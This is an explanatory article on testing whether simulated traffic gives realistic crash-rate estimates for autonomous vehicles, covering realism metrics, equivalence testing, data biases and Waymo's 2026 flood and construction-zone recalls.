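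Training a vehicle on dangerous scenes also does not produce a crash rate. Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* describes a project that trained driving software on simulated crashes and near misses, which are about a thousand times as common as crashes in simulated tests. The vehicle's safety performance improved by 90%. That figure compares the vehicle before and after training and is not an estimate of how many miles it would drive between crashes.

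Importance sampling finds crashes and records how likely each one was, so developers can fix the most probable failures before the more dramatic but less likely ones. In testing Autoware, Liu and colleagues estimated its crash rate and found three faults. It froze in a roundabout, did not give way to aggressive drivers when it had priority, and stopped in the middle of junctions for cars facing a red light. They reported the freezing to Autoware's developers, who fixed it. A later release would need new runs, because fixing a fault changes which situations are dangerous and therefore which ones the sampler should oversample.

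## Testing whether synthetic driving is realistic

Before relying on a crash rate from simulation, researchers can test the simulated traffic's fidelity, meaning how closely it matches real driving on stated measures. They have not agreed on which measures to use. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed ten earlier surveys of test-scene generation and found that all ten cited a lack of standard metrics as a problem.

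Synthetic driving can be realistic in several senses. A single trajectory is plausible if a real road user could have followed it. A large set of trajectories matches real distributions if speeds, gaps and manoeuvres occur as often as they do on the road. A simulator matches outcomes if the vehicle under test has near misses and crashes as often as it would in real traffic. Estimating crash rates requires a simulator that matches outcomes, but most tests check only plausibility or distributions.

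A simulator can produce plausible trajectories in the wrong proportions. For example, it might replay real recorded cut-ins but pick the closest 1% ten times too often, so the vehicle under test would face ten times too many dangerous ones.

A simulator can also match recorded distributions and still produce the wrong outcomes. Suppose the test vehicle brakes hard for a plastic bag while another car follows 20 metres behind, both at 15 metres per second. If both cars brake equally hard, the gap shrinks by 15 metres for each second the following driver takes to react. A driver who reacts after 1 second stops 5 metres short, and one who reacts after 1.5 seconds hits the vehicle. If recorded drivers rarely braked that hard, two traffic models with these two reaction times could both closely match the recorded speeds and gaps, but they would give very different crash rates for a vehicle that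 often brakes for plastic bags. A simulator can also match a recorded crash rate with unrealistic driving, as when developers tune it to that rate.

### Plausible trajectories

The simplest check is whether the generated cars move in physically plausible ways. In *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner (2026) calculate each car's acceleration and its jerk, which is how fast the acceleration changes. They apply three limits: 0.8 times gravity for total acceleration (about the grip of dry asphalt), 3 metres per second squared for sideways acceleration, and 5 metres per second cubed for sideways jerk.

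The limits on sideways acceleration and jerk are stricter than what a car can physically do. A smooth lane change of 3.5 metres in 3 seconds has a peak jerk of about 5.1 m/s³, just over the limit. An emergency swerve of the same width in 2 seconds reaches a sideways acceleration of 5.5 m/s² and a jerk of 17 m/s³, so it fails both limits even though the tyres would hold. Real drivers sometimes swerve like this, so Mammen and colleagues subtract the share of training trajectories that pass from the share of generated ones that pass. A strongly negative result means that the model generates movements that the data do not support. If the result is strongly positive, the model generates more cautious driving than the data it was trained on, which is just as worrying for a crash estimate because abrupt manoeuvres are missing.

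Mammen and colleagues tried the method on a VAE trained on about 44,600 manoeuvres from German highways, and examined the latent code into which it compresses each manoeuvre. A linear formula applied to the code explained at least 94% of the variation in a car's starting and final speed and position, but only 7% to 54% of the variation in the accelerations in between and their timing. A small neural network explained 46% to 67% for the accelerations and their timing. They attribute this to their own description of the manoeuvres, which splits each one into three phases that the model need not follow. But how hard and when a car accelerates largely determines how dangerous a cut-in is, so a tester can't make cut-ins more abrupt by increasing one number in the code.

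A trajectory can obey physics and still be something nobody would drive. *Realistic Extreme Behavior Generation for Improved AV Testing* (Dyro, Foutter and colleagues, 2024) uses a trained model of driving behaviour as the standard for what people do. The method starts from a recorded scene without a collision and adjusts the model's weights until one vehicle hits another. The weights must stay within a set distance of their trained values, and may not move in the directions that would most quickly worsen the fit to the training data. In one resulting crash, a vehicle turns right too widely and hits traffic waiting in the oncoming lane. The crashes are individually believable but, like any search for crashes, the method does not give a crash rate.

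### Speeds, gaps and other distributions

To compare whole sets of trajectories, analysts divide the values of a quantity such as following distance into ranges. They then compare the share of real cases in each range, *p*_i, with the share of synthetic ones, *q*_i. The Hellinger distance, √(1 − Σ√(*p*_i *q*_i)), is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ *p*_i ln(*p*_i/*q*_i), is also 0 for identical distributions, but it is infinite if any range contains real cases and no synthetic ones.

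Both measures give little weight to ranges of values that rarely occur. In the table, simulator A gets dangerous gaps right but ordinary ones wrong, and simulator B does the opposite.

| | Short gaps | Medium gaps | Long gaps | Dangerous gaps | Hellinger distance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 20% | 59.99% | 20% | 0.01% | – | – |
| Simulator A | 25% | 49.99% | 25% | 0.01% | 0.071 | 0.020 |
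| Simulator B | 20% | 59.999% | 20% | 0.001% | 0.005 | 0.00014 |

Simulator B is about 15 times closer to reality by Hellinger distance and more than 100 times closer by KL divergence, yet it produces dangerous gaps only a tenth as often as they really occur. In practice nobody would notice, because even a perfect simulator differs from a finite record by a Hellinger distance of about √((*k* − 1)/(8*n*)) for *k* ranges and *n* recorded cases. With 20 ranges and 1,000 recorded gaps this is 0.05, ten times simulator B's distance.

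Comparing one quantity at a time also misses unrealistic combinations. For example, half the drivers on a road might travel at 20 metres per second, 30 metres (1.5 seconds) behind the car in front, and the other half at 10 metres per second, 10 metres (1 second) behind. A model that pairs these speeds and gaps at random would reproduce both distributions exactly, but it would put a quarter of its drivers only half a second behind the car in front. Analysts can catch this by comparing quantities that combine speed and distance, such as time to collision.

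### Classifiers that try to tell real from synthetic

Analysts can train a classifier to tell real scenes from synthetic ones, as Bahl and colleagues did with particle collisions, instead of choosing which quantities to compare. If half of the test scenes are real, an accuracy of 50% means the classifier found no usable difference. The best possible accuracy is then 50% plus half the total variation distance between the distributions of real and synthetic scenes.

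A classifier may reach high accuracy by detecting differences that don't affect crash risk. For example, if sensor noise makes recorded positions jitter by a few centimetres and simulated paths are smooth, it can be right almost every time. Low accuracy doesn't show that the simulator gets the risk right, either. For simulator B, the total variation distance is 0.00009, so even the best classifier would be right only 50.0045% of the time, and distinguishing that from 50% would take about 500 million test scenes. Someone who knew to count dangerous gaps could detect the difference with only about 65,000 recorded scenes.

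The classifier's score for each scene is more informative than its overall accuracy. If it gives a scene an 80% chance of being real, such scenes are about four times as common in the real data as in the synthetic data. An analyst could count each such synthetic scene four times to correct the proportions, as in importance sampling. This requires many real scenes to learn from, so it won't work for most crashes.

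### The Waymo realism score

The best-known public benchmark is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents*, an entrant's program receives a map and one second of recorded traffic, then simulates 32 versions of the next eight seconds for every vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist. Each recording has only one real continuation, so the score measures how probable that continuation is, based on the 32 simulated ones.

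For each road user, the scoring program sorts the simulated values of a feature into a histogram and looks up the probability of the recorded value. If a third of the simulated speeds fall in the same range as the recorded speed, the probability is one third. The features cover motion (speed, acceleration and turning), interaction (collisions, distance to the nearest road user and time to collision) and the map (leaving the road, distance to its edge and, since 2025, running red lights). The final score is a weighted average of the results, with motion counting for 20%, interaction for 45% and the map for 35% (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026, *TerraZero*).

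Waymo requires entrants to keep the program that drives its car separate from the one that drives the other road users, so that someone could in principle plug in a new software release. But the score measures only how closely all the simulated road users, including Waymo's car, match the recorded driving. It does not test how traffic would respond to a car that drives differently, and a crash estimate for a new release depends on that response.

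The top scores are almost identical. *RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) lists its own model at 0.7867, followed by TrajTok at 0.7861 and a version of the SMART model at 0.7856, all with the 2025 weights. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports 0.7855 for another version, SMART-R1, and 0.7145 for its own model, which lets users steer the simulated drivers. Waymo held no formal challenge in 2026 but kept the leaderboards open (Waymo, *Challenges*).

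Ahmadi and colleagues trained a version of SMART directly on the score, which raised it from 0.7824 to 0.7867. On a separate set of scenes, where they could measure sampling error, the standard error was about 0.0003, so the order of the leading models is hardly meaningful. They suggest that scores may be levelling off partly because of faults in the metric.

*How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, by New York University researcher Daphne Cornelisse, examines faults in a score for how realistic synthetic driving is. On scenes where no vehicle collided or left the road, 32 copies of the real trajectories scored 0.820, and random driving scored 0.454. Collisions and leaving the road each account for 25% of the score. Adding one collision to every rollout (a simulated run of a scene) cut the score from 0.82 to 0.57. Adding a collision at every step of a single rollout barely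 changed it, because the score registers only whether a rollout contains a collision. The score also ignores when events happen.

The score can miss large errors in crash rates. If one in every 1,000 of a road user's rollouts contained a false collision, the collision part would fall by about 0.001 and the total by a quarter of that, 0.00025, which is less than the standard error. A car at 30 miles per hour covers a fifteenth of a mile in eight seconds, and at the Michigan rate it would crash in about one in 5 million such stretches. A simulator could therefore produce 5,000 times too many crashes and its score would fall by less than the standard error.

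The recordings also contain false crashes. In 5,000 random scenes from the training data, Cornelisse found a collision in 4.2% of trajectories and a vehicle or person off the road in 16.3%. The data show ordinary driving, so nearly all of these collisions must be labelling errors. If they were real, the crash rate would be about 200,000 times Michigan's. Cornelisse then scored a program that reproduced the recorded trajectories but never collided or left the road. It got 0.72, lower than a model that learned to copy the false collisions would get, and would have placed 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard.

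A direct comparison of realism and safety supports the same conclusion. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained driving programs by self-play, in which a program learns by driving among copies of itself. They also trained some of the programs to imitate a small amount of human driving, and compared them with a version of SMART.

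| Program | Human driving data | Realism score | Collisions among copies of itself | At-fault collisions among replayed human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 52 days | 0.755 | 6.1% | 1.6% |
| Self-play with some human data | 30 minutes | 0.725 | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Self-play alone | None | 0.680 | 1.0% | 2.1% |

SMART has the highest realism score, but copies of it also have by far the most collisions with each other. Real drivers almost never collide in nine-second scenes, so choosing a traffic model by its realism score would mean choosing the one with the least realistic crash rate. Even a collision rate of 0.2% is far above the human rate.

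The surrounding traffic also affects how often the vehicle under test crashes. The program trained with 30 minutes of human data had collisions of any kind in 0.2% of cases among copies of itself and in 2.0% among replayed human drivers. Part of the difference is an artefact, because replayed cars cannot react and sometimes drive into the program's car from behind. But the program still caused collisions in 0.7% of cases among replayed drivers, which is more than the 0.2% total among copies of itself.

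### Small samples and equivalence testing

Researchers often claim that synthetic data is realistic because a significance test found no difference between it and real data. With few real cases, such a test can detect only large differences. In a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test against a very large synthetic set, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions is significant at the 5% level only if it exceeds about 1.36/√*n*, where *n* is the number of real cases. With 5,000 real crashes, that threshold is about 2 percentage points. With 20, it is about 30 points, so a badly wrong simulator would usually pass. Wu and colleagues found a 12-point gap in crash severity with 130 real rear-end crashes, which is about the threshold for that sample size.

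In equivalence testing, the synthetic data pass only if the real data show that the difference between them is smaller than a limit the analyst chose in advance. Too little data therefore leads to "undecided" instead of a pass. Wu (2026) applies this to simulated rear-end crashes in *Generation and Validation of Representative Pre-Crash Scenarios*, using a region of practical equivalence, the range of differences too small to matter in practice. The analyst chooses quantities that matter for the safety assessment, a statistic for each quantity and a margin for each statistic. Bayesian inference then gives a probability distribution for each statistic, and the analyst combines the verdicts on the statistics into an overall one.

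*A new Bayesian two-sample t-test for effect size estimation under uncertainty* (2019) gives a common decision rule, which accepts equivalence if the interval containing the most probable 95% of values lies entirely inside the equivalence region. The table applies this rule, using approximate intervals, to a simulator in which 20% of crashes are severe, with a margin of 5 percentage points either way.

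| Real crashes | Severe | 95% interval | Significance test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9 (30%) | 17% to 48% | No difference found | Undecided |
| 600 | 120 (20%) | 17% to 23% | No difference found | Equivalent |
| 600 | 210 (35%) | 31% to 39% | Different | Not equivalent |
| 10,000 | 2,150 (21.5%) | 20.7% to 22.3% | Different | Equivalent |

The significance test's result depends on the number of crashes as well as the simulator's error, so a simulator can pass with 30 crashes and still be far off, or fail with 10,000 because of an error too small to matter.

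Whether synthetic driving passes as realistic depends on the margin, the largest difference from real driving that counts as negligible. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) notes that no margin is uniquely correct, and suggests showing how the result changes as it varies. One way to choose a margin is to start from how much error the final estimate can tolerate. If a braking system prevents 90% of minor crashes and 50% of severe ones, an error of 5 points in the share of severe crashes changes the estimated share of crashes prevented by 2 points. A developer who can tolerate an error of only 1 point in that estimate needs a margin of 2.5 points for the share of severe crashes.

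For rare events, the margin allowed between simulated and real rates has to be a ratio. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) gives an illustrative example with 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 1,415 in 50,000 simulated ones (2.8%). A margin of 2 percentage points would be reasonable for events this common. But for a crash that happens once in a million encounters, a simulator that never produced a crash would pass with the same margin.

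### Synthetic collisions beside reported ones

California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles to report their collisions. *Synthetic versus real* (Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi, 2025) compares 282 of these reports, all involving vehicles that were driving themselves, with 1,049 simulated collisions from DeepScenario. DeepScenario's developers used search programs to find situations in which Apollo, an open-source driving program, crashes in simulation. The comparison excludes near misses and uses five features: weather, lighting, road surface, road condition and collision type.

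| Share of collisions | California reports | DeepScenario |
|---|---|---|
| In rain | 5.0% | 49.2% |
| In daylight | 62.8% | 50.4% |
| Rear-end | 63.5% | 41.4% |
| Sideswipe | 17.4% | 34.6% |
| With a pedestrian | 0.4% | 10.1% |

The shares differ sharply, in the case of rain because DeepScenario used two kinds of weather about equally often. Song and colleagues also compared individual collisions by turning each one into a list of ones and zeros and calculating the distance between lists. Of the 24 distinct synthetic collisions, 17 had an identical counterpart in the reports. The average distance from a synthetic collision to the nearest real one was 0.17, compared with 0.68 from a real collision to the nearest other real one. They concluded that the two sets are similar despite the different shares.

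That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the 24 distinct collisions are every combination of the two kinds of weather, two kinds of lighting and six collision types that occur in DeepScenario. The 17 matches mean only that the Californian reports include 17 of those combinations. The lists contain no speeds, distances or movements, so two very different crashes can count as identical. The study does clearly show that synthetic collisions can belong to the same categories as real ones and still occur in quite different proportions.

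Neither measure gives a crash rate for any condition. Rain fell on 18.6% of days in San Francisco, but only 5% of the reported collisions happened in rain. This could be because companies tested less in the rain, but checking that would require the miles driven in each kind of weather, which the reports leave out. The reports also cover several companies' software, whereas every synthetic collision involves Apollo.

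### How much road data a crash rate needs

Real crashes are the only direct check on a simulated crash rate, and it takes about ten of them to detect that the true rate is twice the simulated one. Suppose a simulator gives 3 crashes per million miles for human drivers, and an analyst has records of 3 million miles. If the simulator is right, the records contain 9 crashes on average. If the true rate is twice as high, they contain 18. An analyst who rejects the simulator at 15 crashes or more would wrongly reject a correct simulator about 4% of the time, and would detect a true rate twice as high about 79% of the time. Detecting a 10% difference as reliably would take about 640 crashes, or 210 million miles.

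Realism scores are based on small driving records. The 52 days of driving used to train SMART would come to about 37,000 miles at 30 miles per hour, and at the Michigan rate human drivers would have about 0.1 crashes over that distance. Whatever statistic is used, comparing a simulator with a record this small can't show whether its crash rate is right, half the true rate or ten times too high. A good score shows that the simulator's ordinary driving looks realistic.

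### Forecasts checked against road results

The most convincing test would be to publish a crash rate forecast by simulation before the vehicle drives, then compare it with the actual rate. The forecast would have to specify the software release, the roads and the kind of crash, so that nobody could adjust it later to fit the results.

Some studies have partly tested whether synthetic driving is realistic. Liu, Prato and Markkula checked their estimates for the Leeds junctions against police records, but those crashes had already happened, involved human drivers and were too few to distinguish a good forecast from a mediocre one. Engineers have also compared simulations of a vehicle with runs on a proving ground. Song and colleagues describe a 2021 method that accepts a simulation model if its results stay within a set tolerance of the proving-ground results. This tests whether the simulated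 car brakes and steers like the real one, but not whether the simulated traffic around it is realistic.

Waymo's fleet has now driven far enough to properly test simulation-based forecasts of the more common crashes. It has had about 180 injury crashes, which gives their rate a standard error of about 7%, so a forecast that was wrong by a quarter would be easy to detect. It has had only about three crashes involving a serious injury or a death, so a forecast of their rate could be wrong severalfold and still be consistent with the record.

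The total combines many software releases, but a forecast would cover only one. If that release had the same injury crash rate as the releases combined, distinguishing that rate from one twice as high would take about 13 million miles of driving. A fleet driving 5 million miles a week covers that distance in under three weeks, so a developer could forecast a release's injury crash rate before launch and find out within a month whether the simulator had been wrong by a factor of two.

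## Biases that a good fit to the data leaves in place

A realism test compares synthetic driving with a record of real driving, so it cannot reveal a fault that both share. If researchers film only dry roads and their simulator produces only dry roads, the test will not detect that wet roads are missing. These errors come from choices about what to record and simulate, and they add to the errors from a wrong tail shape or a sampler that misses a type of failure.

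### Few sites, fair weather and noisy tracks

Many traffic models have been trained on NGSIM, which the US Federal Highway Administration collected in 2005. Its two freeway recordings, from Interstate 80 and US Route 101 in California, last 45 minutes each and cover 500 to 640 metres of road. O'Kelly and colleagues trained their imitation models on the Interstate 80 recording. Newer datasets are often filmed from drones. Researchers made highD, a widely used German dataset, by filming six stretches of motorway near Cologne in sunny, calm weather.

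The choice of site can greatly raise or lower a crash estimate. Vehicles at the Ann Arbor roundabout crash about 65 times as often per mile as vehicles in Michigan as a whole, so a simulator of that roundabout overstates the risk of driving statewide. A simulator of a straight motorway would probably understate it. The usual remedy is to simulate each kind of road separately and weight the results by miles, which works only for kinds of road that someone has recorded. Suppose a vehicle has 20 crashes per million miles at roundabouts and 1 elsewhere, and drives 1% of its miles at roundabouts. Its overall rate is 1.19 crashes per million miles, but a simulation that spends half its miles at roundabouts gives 10.5.

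Drones need daylight to record traffic, and some automated vehicles seem to have trouble in poor light. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (2024) found that automated vehicles crash less than human drivers in most similar situations, but 5.25 times as often at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as often when turning. If a vehicle drove 5% of its miles at dawn and dusk, crashing 5.25 times as often as a human then and half as often in other light, its overall crash rate would be 74% of the human rate. A simulator based on midday recordings would put it at 50%. This is only an illustration, because the study compares crashes without counting miles, so part of the 5.25 could reflect how much these vehicles drive at dawn and dusk.

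Tracking errors matter because danger depends on small differences. Calculating acceleration from three successive positions, 0.1 seconds apart, multiplies the position error by √6/0.1², or about 245. A position error of 10 centimetres becomes an acceleration error of about 24 metres per second squared, more than twice the hardest braking that tyres allow. Analysts smooth the tracks to remove such values, but this also reduces the braking measured in real emergencies. For example, half a second of braking at 8 metres per second squared becomes 4 metres per second squared when averaged over one second.

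Unsmoothed errors have the opposite effect, because they make ordinary encounters look like near misses. They also make some near misses look ordinary, but far more encounters lie on the safe side of the danger threshold, so the count of near misses rises. If the number of encounters falls off exponentially with scale σ toward shorter times to collision (TTC), normally distributed errors with standard deviation *s* multiply the count by e^(*s*²/2σ²). With a scale of 0.25 seconds, TTC errors of 0.25 seconds raise the count by 65%, and errors of 0.5 seconds raise it more than sevenfold.

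A model trained on filmed traffic learns the false near misses created by tracking errors along with the real ones, and comparing the model with the same record can't reveal them. Waymo's training data has a cruder form of this problem, since Cornelisse found collisions in 4.2% of its trajectories, nearly all of them labelling errors. To measure the tracking error, researchers can drive a car with precise satellite positioning through the filmed area and compare its satellite track with the one from the cameras. This test measures how accurately the cameras track one car in ordinary driving, but they may be less accurate when two cars almost touch.

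### How people drive near an autonomous vehicle

Yan and colleagues warned that drivers may act differently around an autonomous vehicle. The simulated risk would be too high if drivers recognise a robotaxi and keep their distance, and too low if they expect it to move off sooner than it does and run into the back of it.

The best-known field evidence comes from the reports that California requires of companies testing automated vehicles. *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* (Goodall, 2021) found that another vehicle hit the automated one from behind in 73% of the crashes that happened in autonomous mode. For human drivers, roughly 16% of crashed vehicles are hit from behind, since rear-end crashes make up 27.8% of reported US crashes and the average crash involves about 1.7 vehicles.

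That contrast could arise even if people drive the same way near these vehicles as near any others. Suppose 16 of every 100 crashes involving a human-driven car are hits from behind. Suppose also that an automated vehicle is hit from behind just as often, but its software avoids all but 6 of the other 84 crashes. Then 16 of its 22 crashes, or 73%, are hits from behind. A vehicle that rarely hits anyone will have a high share of crashes that others cause. Human drivers also leave many light bumps unreported. Separating these explanations requires crash rates per mile on comparable streets.

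Researchers can reduce this bias by training the traffic model on recordings made by autonomous vehicles, as many groups do with Waymo's dataset. The drivers in those recordings were reacting to an autonomous vehicle, but a new software release may brake and give way differently from the vehicle that made the recordings. People also change how they react to robotaxis as the vehicles become common in a city.

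### Perfect perception and changing software

Many simulators give the vehicle's software the true positions of everyone around it. Liu and colleagues make this part of their definition of behavioural safety, which concerns a vehicle that is working properly and "free of errors". This lets them study decisions separately from sensors, but the resulting crash rate underestimates total risk because it leaves out every crash that starts when the software misses an object or detects one that isn't there. A false detection can make a car brake suddenly in front of someone.

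A simulation that assumes perfect perception can leave out a large part of the crash rate even if the vehicle's perception rarely fails. Suppose a vehicle encounters a stopped car or other obstacle in its lane once every 100 miles, and once in 10,000 encounters its software notices the obstacle too late to avoid a crash. The simulation would then miss one crash per million miles, which is a third of the Michigan rate for human drivers.

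An easy way to simulate perception errors is to add random errors to the true positions of road users, but these errors have to persist as real ones do. Suppose the software misses a pedestrian in 10% of camera frames, and a crash takes 20 misses in a row. If each miss is independent, the chance of that is 10⁻²⁰. If low sun hides one pedestrian in 1,000 for the whole approach, the chance is at least one in 1,000. The share of missed frames could be about the same in both cases, so a test of average accuracy would not distinguish them. World models that generate camera images and lidar readings address the problem more directly, provided the generated scenes cause perception errors as often as real ones do.

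Software updates cause a different error because they make recorded behaviour obsolete. An estimate based on old logs is too high if the new release is safer and too low if it has a new fault. Waymo's December 2025 recall shows how fixing one problem can cause another. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, the company linked its cars' failure to wait for stopped school buses to a function that prioritised moving out of other vehicles' way. It knew of 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November 2025, none involving a collision, and had updated the whole fleet by 17 November. A model trained on logs from before the function existed would not reproduce this fault.

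Training can also make a vehicle safer in some situations and less safe in others. 具身研习社 (2026), in *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？*, a Chinese industry column about world models and roadworks, describes research on this "seesaw effect" at Tsinghua University and the University of Michigan. The researchers' remedy is to select the failures most worth learning from instead of adding as many as possible. Because of the seesaw effect, estimating a new release's risk requires testing it in all its traffic, including the situations that its developers did not mean to change.

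### Failures that people do not have

Several simulators reproduce human mistakes. Liu and colleagues' background drivers overlook neighbouring vehicles, and Wu and colleagues created variations of human drivers' rear-end crashes. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* matches its mix of crash types to NHTSA's statistics, and most of its generated crashes involve the front of the vehicle under test. Front impacts are useful for exposing bad planning, but most impacts in the Californian reports came from behind, so a set with the human mix of crashes would not match the mix that these vehicles meet. An estimate based on human crashes is also too low if the vehicle fails in ways that people don't.

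Liu and colleagues argue that testers should not concentrate on rare extremes, because over 90% of autonomous vehicle crashes happened with no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. The figure comes from the matched case-control study, where "normal" road conditions means no construction, maintenance, obstruction or similar condition.

| Crashes of | Number | Normal road conditions | Rain |
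|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance | 2,100 | 93.5% | 11.2% |
| Vehicles with automated driving, in the matched comparison | 548 | 97.3% | 2.9% |
| Human-driven vehicles | 35,133 | 98.6% | 5.2% |

The claim about road conditions is correct, but it does not distinguish autonomous vehicles from human drivers, who have an even larger share of their crashes on normal roads. Unusual conditions were present in 6.5% of the crashes in the first row and 1.4% of the human ones. However, the first row also includes cars with a human at the wheel and driver assistance switched on, so it doesn't cover only autonomous vehicles. For the matched group, the share was twice the human one, but this is based on about 15 crashes.

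The figure also combines two conditions. If normal roads and harmless behaviour were each present in just over 90% of crashes, they could occur together in as few as just over 80%. A car hit while waiting at a red light is also behaving harmlessly, so harmless behaviour before a crash does not mean that the vehicle's software failed in an easy situation.

A condition's share of crashes shows how dangerous it is only when compared with its share of miles. If roadworks and obstructions account for 1% of miles and 2.7% of crashes, a mile there is about 2.7 times as dangerous as an ordinary one. Liu and colleagues are right that testers should cover ordinary driving, since most crashes happen there, but the small share of crashes in unusual conditions is no reason to leave those conditions out.

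### Floods and closed lanes

Waymo's 2026 recalls show how a fleet can fail in conditions that its testing handled badly or not at all. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded 40 mph road in San Antonio, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026). Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed. The company recalled all 3,791 vehicles that used the software.

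There were more construction-zone failures. The April and May events in the table come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the filing for a further recall in November. That recall covered 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

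| Date in 2026 | What happened | What Waymo did |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved its response to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction | Restricted freeway driving, updated the software from 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June |
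| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more entries into closed lanes | Updated the software on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three cars entered coned-off lanes | Stopped freeway driving nationwide, after California had banned it on 11 November |

Waymo said that in the May events its software either failed to recognise the construction zone or put avoiding other freeway hazards first. 具身研习社 points out that the first is closer to a perception error, while ranking the hazards wrongly is a planning error, even though the car ends up in the same place. A simulator with perfect perception could reveal only the planning error, and only if it included closed lanes.

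Waymo's simulator could produce floods before the April incident. In February, Waymo (2026) announced a world model that generates camera images and lidar readings. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a huge variety of videos, which lets engineers simulate situations the fleet has never recorded. The published examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with floating furniture. The company wrote that simulation prepares its software for complex situations "long before it encounters them on public roads".

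Those examples don't include a closed construction zone, but an earlier article about how Waymo's software learns shows a car's path through a construction zone (Waymo, 2023). *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* reports that Waymo also tested its cars over millions of miles on public roads, closed courses and simulated roads before it opened its freeway service in 2025. None of these descriptions lists the simulated cases. They show that Waymo could simulate a flood and had considered construction zones, but not that it had tested a flooded lane on a 40 mph road or a row of cones across a freeway lane.

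The simulator could therefore probably have generated the flood. The car in San Antonio detected the water but wrongly decided to continue at that speed on that kind of road. 具身研习社 notes that situations covered in training can combine with speed, traffic and temporary signs to cause new failures. A flooded cul-de-sac, where cars drive slowly anyway, does not test that decision.

A video of a flood also doesn't show how often the simulator produces floods. To estimate a crash rate, the simulator has to produce flooded high-speed roads and closed freeway lanes about as often as vehicles encounter them. If these conditions never appear in the simulated driving, they add nothing to the simulated crash rate, even if the model could generate them on request.

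### Listing, limiting and monitoring the gaps

Defenders of simulation can reply that a developer doesn't need a complete model of the world. It can list the known gaps, keep the vehicle out of the conditions they affect or put an upper limit on the risk there, and monitor the fleet for anything the list missed. Waymo's record gives some support to each part of this reply but also shows a weakness in each.

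Lists of unusual events leave out the most at the level of detail that matters. A formula by Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates the chance that the next event will be of a new kind as roughly the share of recorded events whose kind has occurred only once. If 20 of 1,000 unusual events are the only ones of their kind, there is about a 2% chance that the next one will be of a new kind. But the estimate depends on how finely the analyst divides the kinds. If all floods count as one kind, a flooded 40 mph road doesn't count as new, so the estimate leaves out the chance of meeting one.

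Keeping vehicles out of a hazard works well if the boundary is simple. A car that does not use freeways cannot enter a closed freeway lane, so Waymo's nationwide suspension of freeway driving removed that risk. Floods are harder to keep cars out of because they move. After the April incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads likely to flood. By 6 May it was still developing a final remedy, and NHTSA wrote that Waymo had to submit an amended report describing one. Closed lanes are also hard to avoid while the cars still use freeways. After the Phoenix entries, Waymo took measures to improve its response to closures, but these did not prevent the seven Bay Area entries on 18 May.

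If a simulator leaves out freeways and floods, its crash rate applies only while the vehicle stays out of them. According to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, California's Department of Motor Vehicles judged that the corrective actions and restrictions already in place were not enough and banned Waymo's cars from freeways.

The data give only a loose upper limit on the risk. Rivers reports that none of the 11 entries into closed lanes in October and November caused a collision. If each entry was an independent trial, the chance of a collision per entry is below about 24%, with 95% confidence. If the fleet drove 5 million miles a week, it covered about 29 million miles in that time, so closed lanes would add at most about 0.09 collisions per million miles. That is about a seventh of Waymo's rate of injury crashes, 0.67 per million miles,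 but eight times its rate of crashes with a serious injury or a death. A collision with road workers at freeway speed could well be one of those more serious crashes.

The entries were not independent, which loosens the limit further. Seven cars made the same mistake on 18 May, and three did so on 9 November. Cars with the same software tend to fail together at the same confusing cones, whereas human drivers differ in attention and experience. An analyst who counts each entry as separate evidence will therefore be too confident. Crash counts have the same problem if one fault can make many cars crash on the same day.

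These events give the most support to monitoring. Waymo's committee reviewed the Phoenix entries, and the company twice restricted freeway driving before any reported collision in a closed lane. In Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), a Waymo spokesperson said the recent encounters on US Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. But the review began on 20 April, nine days after the first entry and one day after five more. The June update did not end the problem, and three cars entered closed lanes three days after the 6 November update.

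Monitoring also works best for failures that happen often and usually end harmlessly. At the autumn rate, a fleet driving 5 million miles a week would enter a closed lane about twice a week, so its operator would soon notice. A failure that occurs once in 100 million miles would appear about once every 20 weeks. If that failure usually leads to a crash, as when the software never detects a stopped lorry, the first event the operator sees is likely to be a crash.

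Once monitoring has found a failure, simulation can produce more examples of it. 具身研习社 describes World Engine, a system from researchers at the University of Hong Kong, Huawei and Tsinghua, which rebuilds dangerous moments from driving logs as interactive scenes and varies details such as cone positions or speeds. A developer can then check a repair against hundreds of versions of the same closure. Estimating risk still requires knowing how often these variations occur, which has to come from road data. A frequency estimated from eleven entries has a standard error of at least 30%, and road data give no estimate for a failure that has not yet happened.

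## Combining simulated results with road miles

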